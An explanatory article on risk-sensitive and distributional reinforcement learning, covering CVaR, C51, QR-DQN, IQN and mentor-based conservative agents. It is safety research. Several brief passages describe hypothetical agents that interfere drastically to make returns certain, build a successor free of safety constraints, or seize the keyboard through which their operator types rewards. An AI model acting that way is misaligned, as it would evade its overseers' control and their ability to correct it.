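# Distributional and Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning as a Source of Lasting Caution

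## Returns, chance and ignorance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The standard agent aims for the highest average result. In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, the agent also considers how much its results vary or how bad the worst ones are. Distributional reinforcement learning helps with this because the agent learns the probabilities of its possible results, not only their average.

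Chance and ignorance both matter for safety because either can lead an agent to avoid an action. The agent may not know what the action leads to, or it may know that the action ends in disaster one time in ten. Experience removes the agent's ignorance of the odds but doesn't change the risk of disaster.

### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. The states, or situations the agent can be in, are a good machine and a worn one. At each step the agent picks an action, either keeping the machine or replacing it. Keeping a good machine earns a reward of 1, and half the time the machine then becomes worn. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2 and leaves it worn. Replacing the machine costs 0.5 and brings back a good one.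 "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

The return is the sum of rewards from a given point to the end of the episode, that is, of one run of the task. Rewards that lie further off usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

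G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The machine in Rawat's example never stops running, and the discount keeps its return finite.

A value function gives the expected return from each state under a policy, meaning the average of all possible returns, weighted by probability. The best policy for the machine is to keep it while it is good and replace it when it is worn. With γ at 0.9, the value under that policy is 5.34 from the good state and 4.31 from the worn one.

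Those figures are averages, and individual runs can differ widely from them. Under the same policy, a machine that by luck never wore out would return 10, while one that wore out at every opportunity would return about 2.9. The return distribution gives every possible return from a state and action under a given policy, with its probability. The value function gives only the mean.

An agent that knows the probabilities can compute values without trying any actions. It starts from any guess and repeatedly updates every state's value from the reward and the discounted values of the states that may follow. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 less than 1 percent of the original error remains after 44 sweeps. An agent that does not know the probabilities has to estimate values from experience. In Q-learning, a popular method, the agent keeps one estimate for each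 pair of state and action. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, note that under mild assumptions the estimates converge to the true values.

Learning has then converged, which means that further experience no longer changes the estimates or the policy based on them. Rawat warns that global guarantees of convergence don't exist for agents that can't keep their estimates in a table, which include most agents built on neural networks. Convergence is still the right reference point for defining lasting caution, which is a preference for safer actions that remains after learning has converged.

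### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin may be bent. If 60 of the first 100 tosses land heads, the best estimate of the chance of heads is 0.6, with a typical error of about 0.05. After 10,000 tosses, the typical error is about 0.005. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses, so each further decimal place takes a hundred times as much data. But even someone who knew that the chance of heads was exactly 0.6 and always called heads would be wrong on four tosses in ten.

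Uncertainty about a coin's bias is epistemic uncertainty, also called parameter uncertainty or ignorance. It concerns the model or its parameters, and more data reduces it. Uncertainty about the next toss is aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in the outcome that remains when the model is right. The everyday word for this is chance, and when the outcome is a return, it can also be called return noise.

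The boundary between chance and ignorance is less firm than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stress that changing the model or its inputs can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the usual definition of ignorance as uncertainty that data can reduce. For an agent with a fixed model of its task, the distinction works well enough.

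The distinction between chance and ignorance also clarifies what people mean by risk. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, mapped 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning, found no general definition of risk, and proposed their own scheme. One of their examples is an agent that falls into a hole. If the agent's movements are fully predictable, the hole is dangerous only until the agent learns where it is and can walk around it. They class this as an exploration risk, the only type in their scheme that changes as the agent learns. An agent that sometimes slips at random can still fall in, even if it knows where every hole is.

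### A gamble with known odds

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. The safe action always returns 4. The risky action returns +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

The mean return of the risky action is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, although no single try returns 7. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.9 × 3² + 0.1 × 27² = 81, and the rare loss accounts for nine-tenths of it. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 9 and has the same units as the return.

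The quantile at level τ is the lowest return x for which the probability of getting x or less is at least τ. For the risky action, every quantile up to level 0.1 is −20 and every quantile above it is +10, so the median, the quantile at 0.5, is +10. The lower tail is the worst part of the distribution, and its size is a choice. If it is set at a tenth, the risky action's lower tail consists entirely of losses of 20. The safe action has mean 4, standard deviation 0 and the same quantile, 4, at every level.

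An agent that maximises the mean takes the risky action, because its mean is 7 and the safe action's is 4. The possible loss affects the choice only by lowering the mean. Rawat makes the same point by noting that such an agent would be indifferent between a sure payoff of 100 and a coin flip for 0 or 200. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz observe that most people, by contrast, prefer a sure 50 to a 5 percent chance of 1,000, though the two have the same mean.

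Better knowledge of the odds does not change the agent's choice. If p is the probability of the loss, the risky action's mean return is 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p, which exceeds the safe action's 4 whenever p is below 0.2. The true p is 0.1, so an agent that knows it exactly gambles every time. An agent that is still learning p may hesitate. About 7 percent of agents would meet three or more losses in their first ten tries, estimate p at 0.3 or higher, and switch to the safe action. Their apparent prudence is an estimation error, which will disappear if they keep trying the risky action occasionally.

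Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, illustrate each source of variation with a thought experiment. In the first, a decision-maker who knows the model perfectly starts repeatedly from the same state, and the variance of the returns across runs is the internal variance. In the second, the decision-maker repeatedly collects a new set of data, estimates a model from it, and computes that model's expected return. The variance of these expected returns is the parametric variance. For the risky action, the estimated mean has a standard deviation of 9/√n after n tries, which is 0.9 after 100 tries and 0.09 after 10,000. The standard deviation of the return itself remains 9.

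Sometimes it is sensible to ignore the uncertainty that more data doesn't reduce. Mannor and colleagues had data from a mail-order firm that repeatedly decided whether to send a catalogue to each of its roughly 1.72 million customers. The typical error in the estimated profit per customer fell from 6.4 percent with 0.66 million recorded transactions to 2.9 percent with 16.26 million. The firm had good reason to care about that error, but not about whether a particular customer bought anything, because luck averages out over so many customers.

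Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes an aggressive treatment that gives most patients the best outcome but seriously harms a minority. The hospital's average may be excellent, but each patient, unlike the firm, gets only one outcome. The case for caution about chance is strongest when there are few runs or when a single bad outcome is too large for later good ones to offset.

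### Where risk-sensitive decision-making came from

In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz proposed a criterion that weighs the mean of returns against their variance. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, Howard and Matheson (1972) were the first to bring risk into Markov decision processes, and their paper, *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, also gave the field its name. Howard and Matheson ranked policies by their certain equivalent, the sure amount a decision-maker would accept in place of the random return. They assumed constant risk sensitivity, meaning that the decision-maker's attitude to a gamble does not change with wealth. A single number β then sets the strength of the risk aversion, and for small β the certain equivalent is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance.

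In *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Sobel (1982) noted that the usual criterion was the expected sum of discounted rewards, although practitioners in several fields also cared about the variance of that sum. Sobel's formula gives the variance of the return from a state as the variance that the next step introduces, plus γ² times the average variance from the states that may follow. For Rawat's machine under its best policy, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 around the mean of 5.34.

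Using the variance to choose actions turned out to be harder than computing it. Sobel constructed two plans whose returns were certain from every state, and put the same random first step before each. One of the combined plans then had four times the variance of the other. Algorithms that improve a policy one step at a time depend on a good continuation staying good whatever step comes before it, which does not always hold when plans are judged by variance.

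In both works the decision-maker already knows the transition probabilities, so its caution comes from the objective, not from ignorance. But the vast majority of work on Markov decision processes, as Rigter notes, still optimises the expected value.

It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone why an agent is careful. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), for example, a simulated car has to reach a target, and the short route crosses a hazard the agent has rarely observed. The agent considers a set of probability models that fit its data and judges routes by CVaR, the average return in the worst fraction of outcomes. Before it has any record of a crash, it avoids the short route because it cannot rule out that the hazard is deadly. It still avoids the route once it knows the crash probability, but now because the risk is too high under its objective. A comparison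 agent with the same objective but a single best estimate instead of the set behaves unsafely as long as it has few observations of the hazard.

An agent can therefore stay cautious after it is no longer ignorant, at least in a small simulated world where someone wrote risk aversion into the objective. It is an open question whether designers can build such lasting caution into capable agents and, if they can, whether it would make those agents safe. An agent that is penalized for the spread between +10 and −20 has a reason to settle for the sure 4, but it has the same reason to take any other action that makes its return more certain, including interfering with whatever might cause the loss. A penalty on spread does not by itself distinguish modest ways of gaining certainty from drastic ones.

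## Why caution about ignorance fades and caution about chance stays

The argument that only caution about chance lasts has four steps:

1. A cautious agent gives up some expected return, and it does so because its objective penalises some kind of uncertainty.
2. Data shrink epistemic uncertainty towards zero, and a penalty on that uncertainty shrinks with it.
3. Data do not shrink the spread of the returns that a policy produces.
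4. Once learning has converged, therefore, only a penalty on the spread of returns keeps the agent cautious.

In the gamble from the previous section, the safe action returns 4, and the risky action has a mean return of 7 and a standard deviation of 9. Suppose an agent scores the risky action by its estimated mean minus two standard errors, where the standard error is the typical error of the estimate. After n plays the standard error is 9/√n, so if the estimates are about right, the risky action scores 7 − 18/√n. This score is 1 after 9 plays and reaches 4 after 36, and from then on the agent gambles. A larger penalty only delays the switch. With a penalty of c standard errors, the agent switches after 9c² plays, which is 900 plays for a penalty of ten standard errors.

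Another agent subtracts two standard deviations of the return itself. It scores the risky action at 7 − 18 = −11, whether after a hundred plays or ten million, so it never gambles. But if it subtracted less than a third of a standard deviation, the risky action would score above 4 and the agent would take it every time.

### When data remove ignorance

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) describes a navigation system for automated taxis that faces both ignorance and chance. At the start of each day, the system does not know which roads are busy, and it finds out by driving. However well it knows the roads, traffic lights and pedestrian crossings still delay the taxis at random. Chance persists when the policy and environment are fixed, but this does not establish that the noise an agent measures is chance.

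Data remove ignorance only if the agent gets them. The agent that subtracts two standard errors refuses to gamble until the record holds more than 36 plays, so this rule alone will never lead it to make those plays. They have to come from old records, someone else, or another part of the agent's design that makes it try unfamiliar options. Otherwise the agent stays cautious indefinitely, but only because it never gets the data.

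### Averaging over the worst models

Epistemic CVaR, as defined in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019), is perhaps the plainest form of caution about ignorance. The agent holds a belief that assigns a probability to each possible model of the environment. It computes a policy's expected return under each model, then averages those expected returns over the worst fraction α of its belief. Because the agent takes an expectation within each model, it averages out chance before it considers the worst cases.

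In the running gamble, suppose the agent's belief about the mean after n plays is roughly a bell curve around 7 with a standard deviation of 9/√n. Epistemic CVaR at level 0.05 is then 7 − 2.06 × 9/√n, which is close to subtracting two standard errors, and the agent switches to the risky action after 39 plays. Ordinary CVaR of the return at the same level is −20 for every n, because the worst twentieth of outcomes is all losses.

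Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for tasks with many states. On average, an agent that applies CVaR to its belief underestimates the true value of a policy by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. Stronger risk aversion widens this gap but does not change the rate at which it closes, so four times as much data still halves it. The proof assumes that the data on every action the policy uses grow in proportion to the total, so it does not cover the agent that never plays. Wang and Zhou count the fading as an advantage because the agent becomes bolder as it learns more.

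Eriksson and Dimitrakakis note that once the agent's belief has settled on the true model, its best policy is the same as a risk-neutral agent's. They still consider ignorance the more important target because, they argue, systems in applications such as autonomous driving are nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. If so, a penalty on chance would have little effect there. The taxi example suggests otherwise, and which kind of uncertainty dominates probably depends on how much of the traffic the agent can observe.

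### Events without precedent

Some ignorance never shrinks, because the agent could remove it only by doing what it avoids. Cohen and Hutter (2020) base a safety guarantee on this in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their idealised agent ranks its models of the world by probability and takes the most probable ones until they cover a fraction β of its belief. It then follows the policy with the highest expected return under the worst of those models. With β at 0.95, it ignores only the least probable models, which together make up less than 5 percent of its belief.

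An agent like this avoids trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate the mentor's expected reward. The mentor chooses the action if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

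As the agent learns, its expected return comes to match or exceed the mentor's, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. But Cohen and Hutter also prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably go its whole lifetime without causing an unprecedented event, leaving only the mentor to set such precedents.

The proof relies on the agent's models including, for any event, a copy of the true world that gives zero reward forever once that event happens. If the event is pressing a certain button, the copy and the true model make identical predictions until someone presses it, so no observation before then can make the copy less probable relative to the true model. As long as the agent still considers the copy, pressing the button has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent will find something better to do or leave the decision to the mentor. The probability that this protection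 ever fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the copy's initial probability. If the copy starts at one in a thousand, a β of 0.99999 keeps the risk of failure to 1 percent or less.

The designers do not have to list the events they fear, or even be able to describe them, as long as the agent's models are rich enough to include the spoiled copy. However, the agent retains a reluctance to set precedents rather than an aversion to chance, because within each model it still maximises an expected value. If the mentor often takes the risky action in the running gamble, the agent will eventually learn the odds and gamble too.

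Nobody can run the agent exactly except with very simple classes of models. In a forum post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen added that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and that it was unclear how useful such an agent would be at a safe level of pessimism.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reaches a similar guarantee without a worst-case rule. Its agent maximises plain expected return. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. An agent that has been getting good rewards therefore has little to gain from trying anything new, and its beliefs allow for a large loss if it does.

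The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value, on the same scale as a single reward, falls to −1 or lower. If it assigns probability q to receiving a reward of −L forever, that value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L at 999, a probability of 0.2 percent is enough to make the agent hand over control. Its objective contains no explicit penalty on uncertainty, so this caution comes from its initial beliefs.

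Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The number of these exploratory steps grows roughly as T^(2/3) over the first T steps, so their share of the total shrinks. The expected number of handovers for safety over all time is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the initial probability of the true environment.

The safety guarantee still holds when handovers become rare. If a program of K bits can recognise an event and L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes that event before a mentor has. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L. The protection weakens after the event has first occurred. The agent can cause the event's nth occurrence only if n × log²(n + 1) exceeds L × 2^(−K − C), which is true for any fixed L once n is large enough.

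Ebtekar and Cohen list several limits. The agent is not computable, and it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The guarantee is only as good as the mentors, because it allows the agent to repeat whatever they have done.

In both designs the agent defers less because it spends nearly all its time in familiar situations, but it can still refuse to act in unfamiliar ones. The four-step argument therefore holds for situations the agent knows well, but it would be wrong if taken to mean that all caution about ignorance must disappear.

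### Doubt about the reward

An agent can also be ignorant of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a definition of it. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass, and never thinks of lava. The training maps contain no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore regards both as plausible.

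To stay off the lava, the robot needs a cautious way of planning as well as that uncertainty. It draws a sample of candidate reward functions and picks the route that does best when the worst of them applies. If it maximised expected reward over all the candidates instead, it would act as though their average were certain to be right. On test maps with lava on 5 percent of the ground, the cautious robot reliably avoided it as long as its sensors identified each terrain. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive across it. Avoiding the lava was much harder when a classifier first labelled each patch of ground as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

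A worst-case rule also needs a baseline, because rewards have no natural zero. If the robot compares every route with staying where it is, it tends not to move when it is very unsure. In the tests, the average route from training worked better as a baseline.

Further driving would not reduce this kind of ignorance, because the robot never observes the true reward, but evidence about the designer's wishes would. If the designer answered a question about lava, the robot would have no more reason to be cautious on that point, which is harmless if it has understood the answer. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method cannot work well unless the candidate rewards include a reasonable approximation to the true one. Without one, more evidence could make the robot confident in a wrong reward, and the method has no lasting guarantee like those of the two mentor-based designs. Until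 the robot becomes confident, it is also wary of good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

### Harm that adds no spread

Caution about chance has a different gap, because it adds no penalty for harm that is certain. Suppose the running gamble example had a third action that earns 26 but always destroys property worth 20, for a net return of 6. An agent that subtracts two standard deviations from the mean return gives this action a score of 6, the safe action 4 and the gamble −11. The agent refuses a one-in-ten chance of ending up at −20, but it destroys the property every time because the payment more than covers the loss.

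Here the reward at least counts the damage. Suppose instead the action earns 6 and the reward omits the damage. The agent faces the same certain reward of 6 and makes the same choice, though the true result is −14.

A risk measure depends only on the distribution of measured returns. Two actions with the same distribution get the same score, even if their other effects on the world differ. No amount of risk aversion can therefore correct a wrong reward. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues similarly use "domain risk" to mean risk that comes from chance, so a bad outcome that follows an action with certainty does not count.

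Risk aversion can even make the choice worse. Suppose a harmless fourth action has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent that maximises the mean would prefer it to the destructive action, which gives a certain 6. The agent that subtracts two standard deviations scores the harmless action at 5, so it prefers the destructive one.

### Combining the two kinds of caution

A single objective can produce both kinds of caution. Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR at level α to the total return while the agent is still unsure of its model, so the worst cases include both bad models and bad luck. They prove that the result equals the expected return against an imaginary adversary that can make any course of events at most 1/α times as likely, which is a factor of 20 when α is 0.05. The adversary can raise the probability of bad models, of bad luck within a model, or of both. Once the agent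 is certain of its model, the adversary can only change the probability of bad luck. The agent's caution therefore shifts from ignorance to chance as it learns, without any change to the objective.

In the simulated driving task in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, the short route beats the detour on average, but about 27 percent of drives on it end in a crash. The agent that was cautious about both ignorance and chance never crashed, however much data it had about the hazard. After k crossings of a hazardous square without a crash, a crash probability p stays in the agent's set of plausible models as long as (1 − p)^k is at least some chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, ten clean crossings leave probabilities of up to 26 percent in the set, and a hundred leave only those up to 3 percent. An agent that relied on this set alone would therefore become less cautious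 with every clean crossing.

*SEVI* (2026) reports a similar benefit for robots on tasks such as inserting a USB plug. Its measure of ignorance fell consistently as the training data covered more of the task. The robot switched to a recovery behaviour when its planned action looked too dangerous or too unfamiliar. Using both signals cut unsafe events by 23.5 percent compared with using predicted danger alone, and by 31.1 percent compared with using unfamiliarity alone. The danger signal was the predicted likelihood of breaking a safety constraint, not the spread of returns, so the result supports combining two kinds of caution more than any particular risk measure.

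Caution about ignorance may also protect against some errors in the reward. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent whose operator types in its rewards. The agent cannot tell from its data whether its reward is the number typed or the operator's satisfaction. If it keeps considering both possibilities, seizing the keyboard has a low worst-case value, because that would not satisfy the operator. They present this only as an informal argument and call for more rigour before anyone relies on it.

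Both kinds of caution can still fail to prevent the destructive third action. If a mentor has taken it often and the agent knows exactly what reward it gives, the action is neither unfamiliar nor variable. Only doubt about whether the reward is right would give the agent a reason to stop, and that doubt ends once the agent becomes confident of its reward, rightly or wrongly.

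## Learning the whole distribution of returns

An agent that penalises the spread or the lower tail of its returns needs to estimate that spread or tail, but a value function gives it only the mean. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) revived the old idea of having the agent learn the probability distribution of its returns, much as it would learn their mean. Most later methods build on theirs.

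### One backup by hand

A backup updates the estimate for one state and action from the estimates for whatever may follow. In the ordinary version, known as the Bellman equation, the value of an action is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state and action. The distributional Bellman equation leaves out the averaging:

Z(s,a) =ᴰ R + γZ(s′,a′)

Here Z(s,a) is the random return from taking action a in state s, R is the reward, s′ is the state that follows, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The small D means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, though they may differ on any particular run.

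Suppose an action earns 1 and leads to the gamble from the earlier sections, which returns +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. With γ at 0.9, the agent multiplies each outcome by 0.9 and adds 1. The good outcome becomes 10, the bad one becomes −17, and their probabilities stay the same. The mean is 7.3. An ordinary agent would get the same mean from 1 + 0.9 × 7, without representing the −17.

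If the action leads to the gamble only half the time, and otherwise to a state with a guaranteed return of 4, the agent mixes the two distributions and gets 10 with probability 0.45, 4.6 with probability 0.5 and −17 with probability 0.05. The loss is now less likely, but the agent still represents it separately from the other outcomes.

The backup has turned two possible returns into three, and further backups can keep adding more. Practical methods therefore store an approximation of the distribution, and the three standard methods differ in what they hold fixed.

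### C51: fixed returns, adjustable probabilities

Bellemare and colleagues built their agent, C51, on DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network and learned to play Atari video games. For each action, DQN outputs one value, whereas C51 outputs a probability for each of 51 fixed returns, called atoms. The atoms run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4.

After each step in the game, C51 picks the next action with the highest mean return, multiplies every atom by γ and adds the reward. The shifted atoms usually fall between the fixed ones, so C51 projects them back by splitting each one's probability between its two fixed neighbours, with more going to the nearer one. The network then adjusts its predicted probabilities towards the result, using a standard classification loss.

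With coarse atoms at −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, the outcome of 10 in the worked example matches an atom exactly. The outcome of −17 falls between two atoms, so 70 percent of its probability goes to −20 and 30 percent to −10. The mean is still 7.3, but the standard deviation rises from 8.1 to about 8.2, because splitting an outcome between atoms always adds some spread.

Returns outside the range are a bigger problem because C51 moves them to the nearest end. With its actual atoms, it would record the −17 as −10 and put the mean at 8. No risk measure applied afterwards could recover the true size of the loss.

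### QR-DQN: fixed probabilities, adjustable returns

In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) reversed this arrangement by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. Their agent, QR-DQN, outputs N returns for each action and gives each one a probability of 1/N. Each return estimates the quantile at the midpoint of its share of the probability. With ten returns, the quantile levels are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.

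This removes the need for a range, but a coarse set of quantiles can miss a rare disaster. For the gamble, ten quantiles give −20 once and +10 nine times, which matches the true distribution exactly. Four quantiles sit at levels 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, where the true quantile is always +10, so the agent would treat the gamble as a sure gain of 10. QR-DQN used 200 quantiles in the Atari games, so its lowest level was 0.0025, and it could miss a disaster with a probability below one in 400 in the same way.

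QR-DQN learns its quantiles with the quantile regression loss. If θ is the current estimate of the quantile at level τ and y is a sampled return, the loss is

τ(y − θ) if y is above θ, and (1 − τ)(θ − y) if y is below θ.

For τ = 0.05, a return below the estimate costs 19 times as much per unit of error as one above it, which pulls the estimate towards the bottom of the distribution. To reduce the loss, the agent raises θ by ατ whenever a return lands above it and lowers θ by α(1 − τ) whenever one lands below, where α is a small step size. Only the side matters, not the distance. If F is the probability that a return lands below θ, the average movement is

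α[τ(1 − F) − (1 − τ)F] = α(τ − F).

The estimate drifts up while F, the fraction of returns below it, is less than τ and drifts down while F is greater, so it settles at the τ-quantile.

In the gamble, an estimate of the 0.05 quantile that starts at 0 moves up by 0.05α nine times in ten and down by 0.95α one time in ten. On average it falls by 0.05α per try until it reaches −20, below which every return would push it back up. An estimate of the 0.15 quantile that also starts at 0 rises by an average of 0.05α per try until it reaches +10.

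An agent rarely waits for complete returns. QR-DQN instead adds the reward to each discounted quantile of the next state and compares each sum with every quantile of the current state. Dabney and colleagues' best-scoring version also smooths the loss for small errors, so the learned values only approximate quantiles.

### IQN: any quantile on request

In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) dropped the fixed levels. Their network, IQN, takes a level τ as an extra input and outputs the return at that level. During training, the agent draws random levels for both the current and the next state and applies the smoothed quantile loss to every pair. Eight draws per state gave most of the long-term benefit.

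To choose an action, IQN draws 32 levels between 0 and 1 and averages the returns at those levels to estimate the mean. If it draws only from levels between 0 and 0.1, the same average estimates CVaR at level 0.1. A designer can therefore change the agent's attitude to risk by changing how it draws the levels, without changing the network's structure.

### What converges

Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the gamble always returns 4. Comparing this belief with the true distribution quantile by quantile, the error is 24 in the worst tenth of outcomes and 6 in the rest, an average of 7.8. After the backup in the first worked example, the agent predicts 4.6 when the true return is −17 or 10. The average error is now 7.02, exactly nine-tenths of the original, because adding the same reward to both distributions doesn't change the errors and discounting multiplies them by γ.

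This average gap is the simplest of the Wasserstein distances. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, each sweep over all states and actions multiplies the largest such distance by at most γ. The estimates therefore converge to the true return distributions from any starting guess. The proof fails for some other ways of comparing distributions, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, on which C51's loss is based.

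In *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) showed that approximating returns with C51's projection can break the contraction in most Wasserstein distances. They proved a contraction by a factor of √γ in the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities. At γ = 0.9, this guarantees that the distance to the final estimate falls below 1 percent of its starting value after 88 sweeps, compared with 44 for a factor of γ. The final estimate is slightly wrong, but the bound on its error shrinks as the atoms move closer together, as long as the true returns stay within the atoms' range. For fixed quantiles, Dabney and colleagues had already proved a contraction by a factor of γ, measured by the largest gap at any quantile level.

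Those results assume exact backups, but a learning agent has only samples. Rowland and colleagues also proved that learning from samples converges when the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, though with a simpler update than C51's. The quantile method was harder to analyze because its updates don't approximate a contraction. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) proved in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that the quantile estimates converge with probability 1.

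Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that with m quantiles and T rounds of updates, the method's error shrinks roughly as √(m/T), so twice as many quantiles need about twice as much data for the same accuracy. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) extends guarantees for fixed policies to estimates built as weighted sums of features, but none of these proofs covers deep networks.

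The guarantees are weaker for control, where the agent improves its policy while it learns. The mean still converges in the exact case, but the distribution may not. Bellemare and colleagues give an example in which the agent, after a first step, chooses between a sure 0 and a coin flip for +1 or −1. Both have a mean of 0, so both are optimal for an agent that maximises the mean. Under some tie-breaking rules, the agent's prediction for the first step alternates forever between a certain 0 and the coin flip. The predicted mean stays correct, but the predicted standard deviation switches between 0 and 1.

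Rowland and colleagues' 2018 proof for control rules out such ties by assuming that there is only one optimal policy. It also assumes that the agent maximises the mean. Agents that use the learned distribution to maximise something else most need it to be accurate, but Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* that they knew of no convergence result for such agents.

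### Knowing the risk and taking it anyway

Learning a distribution does not make an agent cautious. Apart from occasional random exploration, C51, QR-DQN and the standard form of IQN all choose the action with the highest mean return. Such an agent could learn the gamble's distribution perfectly and still take the gamble every time.

The high scores of the distributional agents C51, QR-DQN and IQN are not evidence of caution, because all three maximise the mean return, as the non-distributional DQN does. Across 57 Atari games, the IQN paper reports median scores of 79 percent for DQN, 178 for C51, 193 for QR-DQN and 218 for IQN, where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 100. One explanation Bellemare and colleagues suggest for the higher scores is that predicting many probabilities gives the network more to learn from. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional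 Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that nearly all the evidence for an improvement came from deep networks, and that it was unclear whether simpler agents benefit.

An agent becomes cautious when it uses a risk measure to choose its actions. With the same learned distributions, an agent that ranks actions by CVaR at level 0.1 refuses the gamble.

### The first IQN experiments

Dabney and colleagues tested this in the IQN paper on six Atari games: Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders. They trained agents that drew their quantile levels in different ways when choosing actions. One used CVaR at level 0.1, another used a milder form of risk aversion, and a third sought risk by favouring high quantiles. A fourth used a weighting that earlier researchers had fitted to human choices between gambles.

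In Asterix and Assault, both risk-averse agents clearly beat the standard agent. The CVaR agent did somewhat worse than the standard agent in Q*bert and Space Invaders. The risk-seeking agent did much worse than the standard agent in three of the six games, and the agent with human-like weights played almost exactly as well as the standard one. Dabney and colleagues could not explain why risk aversion helped, but suggested it might act as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which leads to more points in many games.

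The experiment showed that changing the sampled levels could change behaviour, but it is weak evidence about safety. The researchers compared average scores, which don't show whether the worst games became less bad. Bellemare and colleagues also describe the Atari test suite as deterministic. They attribute its apparent randomness to hidden information, changes in the agent's policy and approximation errors, so much of the spread may not have come from chance in the game itself. The agents also applied their risk measure again at every state, which doesn't necessarily give the best CVaR for the whole game.

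### Later work

A basic quantile network's estimate for level 0.1 can exceed its estimate for level 0.2. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes variants that enforce the right order. Keramati and colleagues developed a variant of C51 that chooses actions by CVaR. For actions it has rarely tried, it shifts probability from the lower tail to the upper tail, so that caution doesn't stop it from learning. In simulations that included treatment for diabetes and HIV, it found good CVaR policies substantially faster than simpler exploration methods did.

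Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested IQN at several levels of caution in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*. A simulated boat had to reach a goal among obstacles and whirlpools, and its sensors could not detect the whirlpools. The researchers trained IQN to maximise the mean and applied CVaR only when testing it, on 150 random layouts at each difficulty. The boat reached its goal in these percentages of runs:

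| CVaR level | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 92.7 | 73.3 |
| 0.75 | 92.0 | 67.3 |
| 0.50 | 54.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.25 | 30.7 | 17.3 |

The most cautious boat was also the least safe. On the easy layouts it ran out of time in only 1.3 percent of runs, so nearly all its failures counted as collisions, a category that included leaving the area. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor safety to CVaR discarding useful information along with the upper quantiles. The training may also have contributed, because the network learned to predict returns for a boat that keeps maximising the mean, and those predictions no longer apply once the boat uses CVaR at every step.

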